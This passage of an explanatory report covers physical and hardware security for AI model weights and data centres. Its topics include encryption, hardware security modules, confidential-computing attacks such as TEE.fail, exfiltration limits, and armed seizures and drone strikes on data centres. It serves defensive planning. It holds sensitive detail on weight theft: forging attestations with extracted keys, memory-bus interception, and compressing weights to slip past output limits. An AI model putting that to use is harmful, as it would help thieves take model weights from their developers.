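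Searches can miss small devices. Guards in GAO's tests at federal buildings missed about half of the prohibited items, and a memory stick is easier to overlook than a baton. Metal detectors react to many devices, but also to belt buckles and tools. Neither a ban nor a search of staff catches a device that arrives with equipment the site has ordered. However, a ban gives staff a clear reason to report any memory stick they see in the data hall.

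Malicious cables are difficult to identify by inspection because many ordinary cables also contain chips. An inspector can compare an X-ray of a cable with one of a genuine sample, but checking every cable in a large data hall would take a very long time. If one cable in 10,000 is malicious and staff inspect 500 at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. It is more practical to buy cables through a controlled channel, number them, keep spares locked up and remove any cable without a number. These measures make it harder for a visitor to swap a cable, but they don't help if the supplier delivered an altered one. Cable checks also miss infected storage and genuine devices with altered software.

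In a sweep, staff search a room for unfamiliar equipment and radio signals. They can spot a rogue network device fairly easily if they have a good list of what should be there. A radio search can find a cable that is transmitting but miss one that is silent at the time, and no sweep finds a memory stick that someone has already taken away. Even if monthly sweeps never miss anything, a device planted at a random time stays in place for about 15 days on average.

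Monitoring the network can shorten that time. The analysts who discovered Agent.btz noticed it trying to send signals out of a classified network, where a program had no legitimate reason to contact an unknown computer on the internet. This can also work on an isolated AI cluster if someone watches the traffic and knows what is normal. Monitoring can reveal infected storage, a false keyboard or a rogue network device once the malware communicates over the site's network, but it can't detect data that a hidden radio sends directly to a receiver outside.

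## What physical access to a server gives an attacker

An intruder who reaches an open rack may be unable to steal the model even if the rack holds a complete copy. If the drives hold only encrypted data, he can take them but can't read them without the key. What he can get depends on whether the weights are stored, moving between machines or in use, because the key is in a different place in each case.

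The key is also a much smaller target than the model. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, while a model with one trillion weights (its learned numbers), at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 60 billion times as much. The difference matters for side-channel attacks, which pick up unintended signals such as a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. RAND says many people think these attacks leak too little data to extract all the weights, but that an attacker could still obtain a key that decrypts them.

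### Weights stored, moving and in use

Stored weights are the easiest to protect. RAND grades defences in five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even SL1 calls for at least 128-bit encryption of stored weights. SL2 calls for 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a key management system, a separate service that checks who is asking before it supplies a key.

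Guessing a 128-bit encryption key would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average, even at a trillion guesses per second, so a thief looks for the place where the owner keeps the key. Some servers store the key themselves so that they can restart unattended, and anyone who steals the whole server gets both the data and the key. A server that has to fetch the key over the site's own network can't decrypt its data once it leaves the building, provided that the key service refuses requests from outside.

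RAND's SL5 allows no way of recovering a lost encryption key, because an attacker could steal a spare. A mistake could therefore destroy the only copy of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Few companies will accept that risk until they are very confident in how they handle keys.

When weights move between machines over an encrypted connection, the two machines agree on a temporary key and hold it in memory, so anyone who taps the cable records only encrypted data. SL1 requires this encryption only on untrusted networks such as the internet, while SL2 prohibits sending readable weights over any unencrypted connection. A developer that trusts its own data hall may stop at SL1, because accelerators exchange huge amounts of data during training and encryption can slow them down. An intruder who taps a cable in that hall could then copy readable weights, just as they could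 from an unencrypted drive.

Weights are hardest to protect while in use, because an accelerator has to calculate with the unencrypted numbers. An ordinary server decrypts the weights before running the model and keeps them readable in memory, where drive encryption doesn't protect them. RAND cites research in which frozen memory chips retained remnants of data, including encryption keys, after a restart. It also cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. With a flaw like this, an intruder who can run a program on the right machine may not need to touch the memory chips.

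### Why encryption fails against an intruder who can wait

RAND argues that encryption alone doesn't stop an intruder who plants hardware or software and waits for an authorised user to unlock the data. The danger is greatest where one login gives access to everything. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. Someone who steals a researcher's login can then do no more than the researcher could. SL2 already requires a hardware security key, a small device employees must have with them to log in, so a recorded password is not enough.

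Staff can also look for planted software by comparing the software on sensitive machines with a protected reference copy, known as a gold image, which RAND recommends doing frequently. This comparison can't reveal a device that sits on a cable and leaves the software unchanged, so a machine that an intruder has reached needs the same treatment as a laptop that has been out of its owner's control.

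### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module is a hardened device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. A server sends it something to decrypt or sign, and the module returns the result. A thief who steals the server's drives therefore doesn't get the key, but an intruder who controls the running server can send the module the same requests the server could. The decrypted model weights also end up in the server's memory, outside the module.

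Attackers can sometimes get into the module itself. RAND's examples of attacks on protected hardware include removing a chip's cover, disturbing its clock or voltage, and firing a laser at a transistor while it operates. RAND calls this difficult but possible, and thinks probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the expertise. If a module goes missing, the operator can replace the keys it held to protect future copies of the weights, but the old keys still open any encrypted copy the thief took earlier.

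For SL5, RAND proposes a version of the module built for machine learning, which would hold the weights as well as their key. It would run the model and allow limited further training, but its hardware would be unable to output the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. RAND also left difficult questions open, including how many of these devices could share a model during training and how to stop someone reconstructing the weights from the devices' outputs.

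RAND says the device should be in a tamperproof enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels. RAND probably meant Level 4, the highest. A developer that copied RAND's wording into a purchase contract would be requiring a certification that doesn't exist. RAND also says that meeting the standard may not be enough, and advises developers to consult national security agencies.

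### Confidential computing and its missing attacker

Confidential computing, which is available on servers that companies can already buy, is meant to protect weights while they are in use. The processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates the program in a trusted execution environment, which even the operating system can't read. Intel sells versions called SGX and TDX, AMD sells SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers a version for its accelerators.

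The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware it is and what software it is running. A developer can set its key service to release the key to the weights only after checking this statement. In theory, the developer could then run a model on someone else's server without the owner seeing the weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights. The key must be created in the trusted execution environment and never leave it. Only audited and signed code may run there, and that code may output only the model's response. The environment must also withstand physical attack, which GPU versions did not do in 2024.

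Makers of these systems had largely left physical attackers out of their threat models, which describe the attackers a product should be able to stop. *TEE.fail*, a study of physical attacks on these systems by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that makers design the server versions for data centres and rely on the operator to keep intruders out. They also wanted to protect far more memory. Intel's earlier design for personal computers could encrypt 512 megabytes, and the server design was meant to reach 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. In the process, makers dropped safeguards against someone altering the memory or replaying its old contents.

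They also chose deterministic encryption, which always produces the same encrypted result when the key, the data and the memory address are the same. An observer can therefore recognise repeated data without being able to read it. A badge that always sends the same encrypted number has a related weakness.

Memory encryption protects less than some researchers had expected. *CCxTrust* (2024), a design for a confidential-computing platform, claims that attackers with direct access to the memory bus, the connection between processor and memory, cannot decrypt the data. But *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already shown that someone watching the bus could learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. It named employees of cloud providers and IT administrators as possible attackers. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of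 the equipment at around $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss.

### The 2025 attacks on server memory

In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three need a device placed on that connection, so the attacker must be able to open the server. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, while Battering RAM also interferes with how the server addresses its memory. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory called DDR4. The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and to three newer processor families.

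The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail came weeks after the other two attacks. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build the equipment for less than $1,000, which is within the budget that RAND assumes for amateur attackers. The attack also requires the attacker to control the server's operating system, so physical access alone is not enough. But confidential computing is supposed to be secure even against an attacker with that control.

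The researchers recovered the keys that Intel machines use for attestation, including from fully updated machines that Intel's system rated as trusted. On AMD's newest version, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside the protected environment. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from malicious software, but not from a device on the memory connection.

With an Intel attestation key, the researchers could sign false statements about any machine. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran work on a graphics processor without any of the promised protection. This undermined the check customers use to see whether protection is on, which is different from reading an accelerator's memory. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for securing memory connections, explains that attacks inside a chip's package are much harder than attacks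 on the connections outside it. Weights in the fast memory packaged with an accelerator are therefore less exposed than weights or keys in the server's main memory.

None of the demonstrations involved stealing a frontier model. The targets included blockchain services and a front end for a language model. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, notes that one of the blockchain targets was a non-production copy and another was on a test network. According to the post, the attack takes about 15 minutes. That is a long time for an intruder who has set off an alarm, but a technician with a valid work order could spend 15 minutes at a server without arousing suspicion.

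An attacker could also use TEE.fail without entering the developer's data centre, so guards and cages there would not stop the attack. The attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key in private and use that key to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. If the developer's key service accepts attestations from any genuine processor, wherever it is, it will send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

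Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates, and SC Media says that neither company intended to issue a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also says that a repair requires hardware changes.

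The makers' position is consistent because they had already excluded these attacks, but customers may have understood otherwise. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's page on the attack, describes confidential computing as appealing to people who upload data to computers they do not control. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* blames exaggerated promises and misconceptions among large and small companies that use the technology. A customer who chose it to avoid trusting the server's operator was relying on it for protection outside the makers' threat models.

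Since the disclosure, some services have started to check where a processor is as well as whether it is genuine. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches: verifying that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and accepting only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes a way for organisations to vouch for machines, and says that guarded data centres resist attack better because the attacker must physically install a device. These measures are sensible, but they make confidential computing depend on physical access control again. For an AI developer, confidential computing is still a useful defence against a hacked operating system or a remote administrator, but a weak one against someone who has a reason to be in the data hall and the tools to open a server.

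### How fast the weights can leave

An attacker who gets past the encryption still has to move the weights out, and a site can slow this by limiting how much data leaves. At SL4, RAND suggests that hardware should restrict all network output from a protected system to a small share of the model's size, such as 5 per cent a year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so removing it all would take 20 years. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network, so removing the same model would take 40 months.

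The SL5 limit looks weaker because it is a fixed amount, which for this model comes to 30 per cent a year. It is stricter than 5 per cent a year only for models larger than 12 terabytes. However, SL5 includes the SL4 controls, so the 5 per cent limit would still apply to network connections. The 50-gigabyte limit also covers drives, discs and paper, and several people must approve each removal.

These times assume that the thief wants every bit. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with four bits for each weight, a quarter of the size in this example. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

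| What the attacker removes | Size | At 50 GB a month | At 100 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, two bytes per weight | 2,000 GB | 40 months | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 GB | 10 months | 5 years |
| RAND's tenfold allowance | 200 GB | 4 months | 2 years |
| A quarter of a four-bit copy | 125 GB | 2.5 months | 15 months |

A tenfold discount is too small if both shortcuts work together, because they reduce the size sixteenfold. RAND says that a larger discount would be preferable, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests that it should be much larger. In the paper's scenarios, compression cut the time needed to remove the weights by several orders of magnitude and made success more likely. These results come from a quantitative model, not an actual theft, and the thief would first need enough access to compress the weights inside the site. But if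 compression reduced the 2-terabyte model a hundredfold, to 20 gigabytes, it would take up less than half of one month's SL5 allowance.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A limit of 100 gigabytes a year would disrupt a popular chatbot, which needs to send out far more than the 3,200 or so bytes a second this allows, or roughly 800 tokens if each token is about four bytes of text. The developer could run several protected systems, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but an attacker inside ten of them could steal the model ten times faster by taking a different tenth from each.

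Limits are more practical where a model serves fewer people. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models at SL5, using strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It says operators could build such sites today with proven technology, whereas RAND's 2024 report had called SL5 currently impossible. The sites are still a design, and the 2026 report recommends detailed planning and prototypes. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends them for national security and emergency response rather than general use.

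Network limits don't apply to data carried out on a drive. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and copying them at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes. Removing a drive that already holds the weights is much quicker. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but it doesn't protect weights copied in decrypted form from a running machine. Staff then have to find the drive before the intruder leaves, and GAO's tests of guards suggest that a search could easily miss it.

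RAND's SL3 includes an arrangement that depends almost entirely on such searches. Up to 50 approved people may work freely with the weights in an isolated room, on computers with no outside connections, as long as no electronic device enters or leaves. Nobody can memorise or write down a useful share of a trillion numbers, so the arrangement is secure as long as the searches work. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to ensure that people are carrying no digital technology.

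## Armed break-ins, seizures and military strikes

Unlike thieves who rely on deception, forged badges or planted devices, armed attackers usually expect to be noticed, and count on leaving before help arrives or being too strong for it to stop them. Robberies, raids, military seizures and stand-off attacks involve very different attackers, aims and risks to the attackers, though people often discuss them as a single danger.

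| Kind of attack | Who can do it | What it can achieve | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robbery | Criminal gangs | Takes hardware, and weights only if the drives are readable | A police investigation and prison |
| Covert state raid | States with trained teams | Could copy weights or plant a device | Captured agents, and a diplomatic crisis if someone traces the raid |
| Open seizure by soldiers | The local government, coup leaders or an invader | Denies the site at once, and could yield weights given time | Certain attribution, then sanctions or war, though rarely arrest |
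| Stand-off attack | States, and some armed groups | Destroys and denies, but yields no weights | Retaliation, often in kind |

### Robbers and a would-be bomber

In October 2007 masked robbers attacked the night manager of a Chicago data centre where the web-hosting company C I Host kept its customers' servers. They stole at least 20 machines. The Register reported that it was at least the fourth break-in there in two years, and customers complained that the company took several days to admit it. Such a delay is dangerous if a stolen server holds passwords or keys, because customers won't cancel them until they know about the theft.

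Such robberies seem to be rare. Mission Critical Magazine's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* cites only five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft at data centres between 2006 and 2016. The true number is probably higher, because the Chicago building alone could account for most of the five, and a company that is slow to tell its own customers about a robbery is unlikely to disclose it to others.

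Robbers have more to gain now, since a rack of AI accelerators is worth far more than a rack of web servers was in 2007. A gang that only wants chips to sell might still take a drive that holds a model checkpoint. If the drive is encrypted and the key is stored on a machine elsewhere, the gang can't read the checkpoint.

Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to knock out about 70 per cent of the internet, but that estimate was far too high because large cloud companies run their services from many sites. According to the US Department of Justice, a member of the public reported his posts on a militia forum, and the FBI arrested him in April 2021 after he collected dummy explosives from an undercover agent. The tip-off led to his arrest before he reached the site's fences or guards. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

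### Raids and seizures

A covert raid would suit a state that wants to take model weights and deny it. No such raid on a data centre is publicly known, but states do raid buildings for information. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had carried Iran's nuclear archive out of a warehouse in Tehran.

A raiding team would need people who could work on the machines as well as people who could get in. If guards caught even one of them, the state behind the raid could no longer credibly deny it and might have to bargain for the prisoner's release. Bribing a technician costs much less, so a state capable of a raid would usually try other methods first. It might turn to force if a site became so secure against hackers and insiders that a raid was the easiest way left. A raid can also be hard to tell from a robbery, so after any armed theft the owner should examine the machines left behind as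 well as list the missing ones.

Armed forces can also seize a data centre openly. When Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021, soldiers entered the data centres of telecommunications companies. The New York Times reported that the soldiers ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and that the soldiers also cut cables without knowing what they were severing. The army wanted to stop people communicating, which took very little time or skill.

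Copying the model's weights would take time, but soldiers who seize a data centre can stay for days, bring in specialists and threaten the staff. Calculating whether responders will arrive in time doesn't help, because the government that would send them has either ordered the seizure or lost control of the area. A developer that runs its model abroad therefore relies on the host government as well as on the building's security.

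A government may not need soldiers to seize a data centre. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that in August 2026 President Vladimir Putin gave the Russian state the power to take control of critically important infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones.

No one is publicly known to have taken model weights by force. This is fairly good evidence that no one has done so by openly seizing an AI data centre, because occupying soldiers would be hard to hide. It is weak evidence against covert raids, since both the thief and the victim might prefer to keep quiet.

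### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS said drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. AWS was better placed to know what happened at its own site, though the two accounts could describe the same event.

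Besides the direct damage, the drone strikes disrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression, which caused water damage, according to an AWS alert cited by Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) describes reports that people across Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps.

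AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers who spread their work over several zones can carry on if one fails. This protects them against accidents such as fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones at once, but in a war the same enemy can hit several. After the first zone in Bahrain was damaged in March, AWS advised customers to move to other regions. Most had done so by April, when disruption to a second zone made the region unavailable.

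On 15 September AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region, or to anything held only in one of its three UAE zones. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* (Reuters, carried by The Times of Israel) quotes the company as saying the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had left in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. AWS is still replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

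News outlets linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that Iran had targeted Microsoft as well as Amazon, but TechTarget noted that only Amazon had reported damage. About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre project. Help Net Security reported in June that Iran had not carried out the threat.

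The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. By then the UAE was already revising its plans for a major AI site. Reuters reported that it was considering spreading the facilities out and building some underground.

### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia and Ukraine have each attacked the other's data centres. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that, from 23 September 2026, Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. On 8, 9 and 10 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the five large data centres run by Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir.

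Yandex confirmed that a fire had stopped operations at Sasovo and that the Kaluga strike had completely disabled several modules. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* adds that the cloud zone linked to Sasovo became entirely unavailable. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* confirms the attack at Vladimir. A monitoring service logged 58,268 complaints in one day after the Sasovo strike, and the Russian Railways website was among those that had problems.

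At first it was unclear what the drones were aimed at. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the Sasovo site is in the grounds of a machine-tool plant whose customers include Russia's defence industry. Two further strikes on Yandex in two days make it much more likely that Ukraine was aiming at the data centres. President Volodymyr Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attacks, but said Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion".

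Nobody has confirmed what happened to Yandex's three AI supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. Yandex used the Sasovo machines to train its language model, YandexGPT. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* repeats a claim by the outlet T-Invariant that all three may be out of service, but Yandex has not said whether they are. They would be very hard for Yandex to replace because they contain American chips that sanctions prevent it from buying. The strikes may have deprived Russia of scarce computing power, but they did not give Ukraine a copy of YandexGPT.

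UA.News also cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems who said the company could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing three could endanger its core services. Days after the third strike, Ukraine hit another data centre, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

### What guards and police can do

Operators already prepare for some kinds of armed attack. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost said that missiles had "not been the top priority" (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Operators had worried for longer about car bombs and smuggled explosives. They use vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry, and these barriers also slow robbers down.

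Armed guards can stop robbers as well as report them. Against a trained raiding party, they can realistically only hold out until police or soldiers arrive, and they have no chance against an army. Arming guards also adds risks at a site that may never be robbed. A guard might shoot a technician by mistake or be working for the thieves.

The law also limits what guards can do. In Britain, private guards generally can't carry firearms. Where guards can be armed, the law usually allows deadly force only to protect life, so a guard may not be allowed to shoot a thief who is walking away with a drive, even if it holds model weights that the owner can never get back.

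Many sites will therefore depend on the local police. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article in Police1, says that companies proposing data centres discuss electricity and water at length but may never have met the police chief. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance who can authorise emergency access, who coordinates with neighbouring forces and how to share information without exposing customers' data. These agreements cost little, and a joint exercise would show how long officers take to arrive. They cannot be relied on in a coup, when the police may be taking orders from the people seizing the building.

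### Destroying the keys

If guards can't hold a building, the owner can make the weights stored there unreadable by destroying the encryption key. That takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting 2 terabytes of weights could take half an hour, and a site under attack may not have that long.

Erasing the stored key is not enough. Machines running the model also have to clear the weights and any key from memory and shut down. Staff must also destroy every other copy of the key that the attackers could reach, including any in a backup or a manager's safe.

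False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seized each year, and a fault or mistake sets off the destruction system once every ten years. There would be 100 false alarms for every seizure. If each one destroyed the only key to a model that cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, false alarms would cost an average of $7.8 million a year, and managers would be tempted to switch the system off.

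It is safer to destroy the key at the threatened site and keep a spare at a distant site, where several people must agree to use it. A false alarm then interrupts service for some hours. RAND's SL5 rules out spare keys. A developer could instead keep a second copy of the weights elsewhere, encrypted with a different key, but it would then have two copies to guard.

Attackers may also threaten staff to make them unlock the data. If releasing the decryption key requires approval from people in another country, nobody in the building can hand it over. This makes employees safer only if the attackers know about the arrangement and believe it. To prevent theft, the remote key service can also refuse all requests when it loses contact with the site, but then anyone who cuts the site's connections can put the model out of service.

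### Copies in other places

The best evidence for keeping copies elsewhere comes from MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. A Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, while the staff were in a shelter at another location. According to Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said preparing for an attack had in effect meant doubling the company's computing capacity.

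Backing up a model costs an AI developer much less than duplicating its computing capacity. Two terabytes of weights fit on one drive, whereas a second training cluster costs about as much as the first. If a strike destroys the cluster and a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere, the developer loses hardware and time but keeps the model. RAND advises keeping few copies of the weights, so one or two encrypted backups in distant places, with the keys held separately, seem a reasonable compromise.

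Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers already offer ways to spread work across regions, but that many customers do not use them. Cost and technical complexity put many off. Some countries also require companies to keep certain data within their borders, and Mint's *Decoded* notes that such rules can restrict recovery when an attack damages infrastructure at home. A government that wants its data to survive a war may have to allow an encrypted copy to be kept abroad.

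Atlantic Council (2026) argues that Ukraine's move to foreign data centres in 2022 took its data out of range of Russian missiles but left Ukraine dependent on network links that Russia could attack. Relying on such links is a serious problem for a chatbot that has to answer users all day, but matters much less for a stored copy of the weights, which only has to be available when someone needs it.

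### Distance, bunkers and orbit

Building far from likely wars avoids much of the danger, but Martin told Stokel-Walker that the United States and China have more room to do this than the Gulf states. Hiding a site is less promising. The Russian outlet Verstka found that Yandex had blurred four of its cloud data centres, including Sasovo and Kaluga, in the satellite images on its own maps. The Insider reports that nobody knows when the company did this, but Ukraine found the sites anyway.

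Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that an underground data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one above ground. A site of 100,000 square feet would therefore cost at least $200 million instead of about $100 million, before energy, cooling and servers. He estimated that the underground site would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound affordable, so the real cost may be higher.

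An extra $100 million is small compared with the $30 billion planned for Stargate UAE, though a campus that size would need far more floor space. The longer construction time may be a bigger deterrent for a company racing its competitors. Underground sites are also harder to cool, maintain and extend. Olshansky doubts that putting a data centre deep underground is realistic, while Ukraine's digital minister says the country is moving digital infrastructure there. Both could be right if Ukraine buries its most important systems and leaves most of its servers on the surface. An AI developer could likewise bury its key servers and one copy of the weights without burying the training cluster.

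Several companies want to put data centres in orbit, mainly for solar power and space to expand. This would put them out of reach of robbers, but not of states with anti-satellite weapons. *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026) quotes experts who warn that armies could attack orbiting data centres and that the debris could make important orbits unusable.

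### Air defence and deterrence

Martin told Stokel-Walker that most security standards for data centres focus on restricting physical access. A fence or an iris scanner does not stop a drone. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which researches data centres, says operators can put protective screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and use radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching aircraft. Screens may limit the damage and a warning gives staff time to take shelter, but neither reliably stops an attack.

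The owner is usually not allowed to stop it either, because aviation law generally forbids jamming or shooting down a drone without official permission. In the United States, a drone legally counts as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime, and private companies are not allowed to jam radio signals. These rules exist because a falling drone can kill people outside the fence, jamming can disrupt emergency communications, and a guard may not be able to tell an attacker from a photographer. Permission to jam would not help much against some newer drones, which don't use radio control signals.

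Air defence therefore falls to the state. The Atlantic Council says that cloud systems Ukraine designates as critical infrastructure get priority for air defence, energy and reconstruction money. Jain objects that a legal designation cannot by itself protect a data centre from drones. Higher priority does help a data centre, but it leaves a country with a fixed number of interceptors fewer to protect hospitals and power stations.

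States can also threaten to retaliate. Ukraine's October strikes show that a state may really retaliate, but they are poor evidence that the threat deters anyone, because Ukraine was responding to attacks that Russia had already made. A country with few valuable data centres of its own has less to fear from retaliation in kind. The victim also has to identify the attacker, which is usually possible after a missile or drone attack in a declared conflict but much harder after a covert raid.

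An enemy can use a data centre's customers to justify attacking it. Iran pointed to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to Israel's government and military. The lawyer Mahmoud Abuwasel told TechTarget about an older case, in which American forces attacked the lines of a British-owned telegraph company in Cuba during the Spanish-American War. The United States said the company had been carrying military messages, and a tribunal later accepted that the attack was justified. One telegraph case doesn't settle the law for cloud computing, but companies that keep military work in separate buildings give an enemy less justification for attacking their other buildings.

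### Who should defend the sites, and who should pay

The 2026 strikes led American think tanks to call for more protection. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that data centres are exposed because they are large, fixed in place and made up of interdependent systems, and that governments and companies can both reduce the risk. A Mint article based on his analysis lists three ways to do so: backups, spreading workloads over several sites and reconsidering rules that keep data inside national borders. A month later, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings themselves as data centres expand.

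Others would go further. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) argued before the strikes that the United States should treat data centres as national defence assets. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security, and for an extra $2 billion in defences by 2030. It compares this with at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing, so the defences would add at most 0.4 per cent. The sum looks affordable if it pays for fences, guards and better networks, but it would not go far if it had to cover air defence for every large campus.

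The strongest objection to having governments defend data centres from missiles is that taxpayers would pay for the interceptors, while the companies choose the sites and keep the profits. The Week's *Data centers* quotes the columnist Rana Foroohar, who says that technology companies were "desperate to take advantage of huge subsidies and cheap energy" in the Gulf. It also quotes Indranil Ghosh, who says the security arrangements in the Gulf deals were mostly meant to keep advanced chips out of China's hands, and that none covered missiles. If governments promise to defend any site for free, companies have less reason to avoid dangerous places.

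There is also a good case for the state to defend data centres, because a company can't lawfully run its own air force and an attack can stop banks and public services that have no say in where a data centre is built. It seems fair for companies to pay for guards, barriers, copies in other regions and the training of local police, while the state defends the country's airspace. Companies that build in a likely war zone could pay towards the extra defence. Insurers already charge more to cover data centres in the Gulf, which gives companies some reason to build elsewhere.

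Customers are also likely to bear part of the cost. After the October strikes, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement excluding liability for drone attacks, although it said many of its services already had similar terms. A developer that rents computing power should check its contract for such a clause, because the provider may not have to compensate it for a destroyed model checkpoint.

Skopenow (2026), a company that sells investigation software, describes a US congressional hearing in April 2026 on whether data centres should have their own critical infrastructure designation. Witnesses said that no single federal agency was clearly responsible for understanding the risk or for leading the response to an attack.

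## Security standards and the protection each level requires

No developer can afford to defend every copy of every model against a state's best agents, so it needs a way to match the defence to the likely attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Most of the measures concern software, networks and staff. The table lists the main physical ones.

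| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures it adds | Attacks these answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Keep weights mainly in the data centres of standard cloud providers, which have guards | Strangers walking in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Guard data centres, admit only authorised people, restrict and log visitors | Tailgating and impersonation |
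| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Keep data centres guarded or locked at all times, sweep them for intruders and unauthorised devices, test them with mock break-ins | Hidden intruders, planted devices and planned deception |
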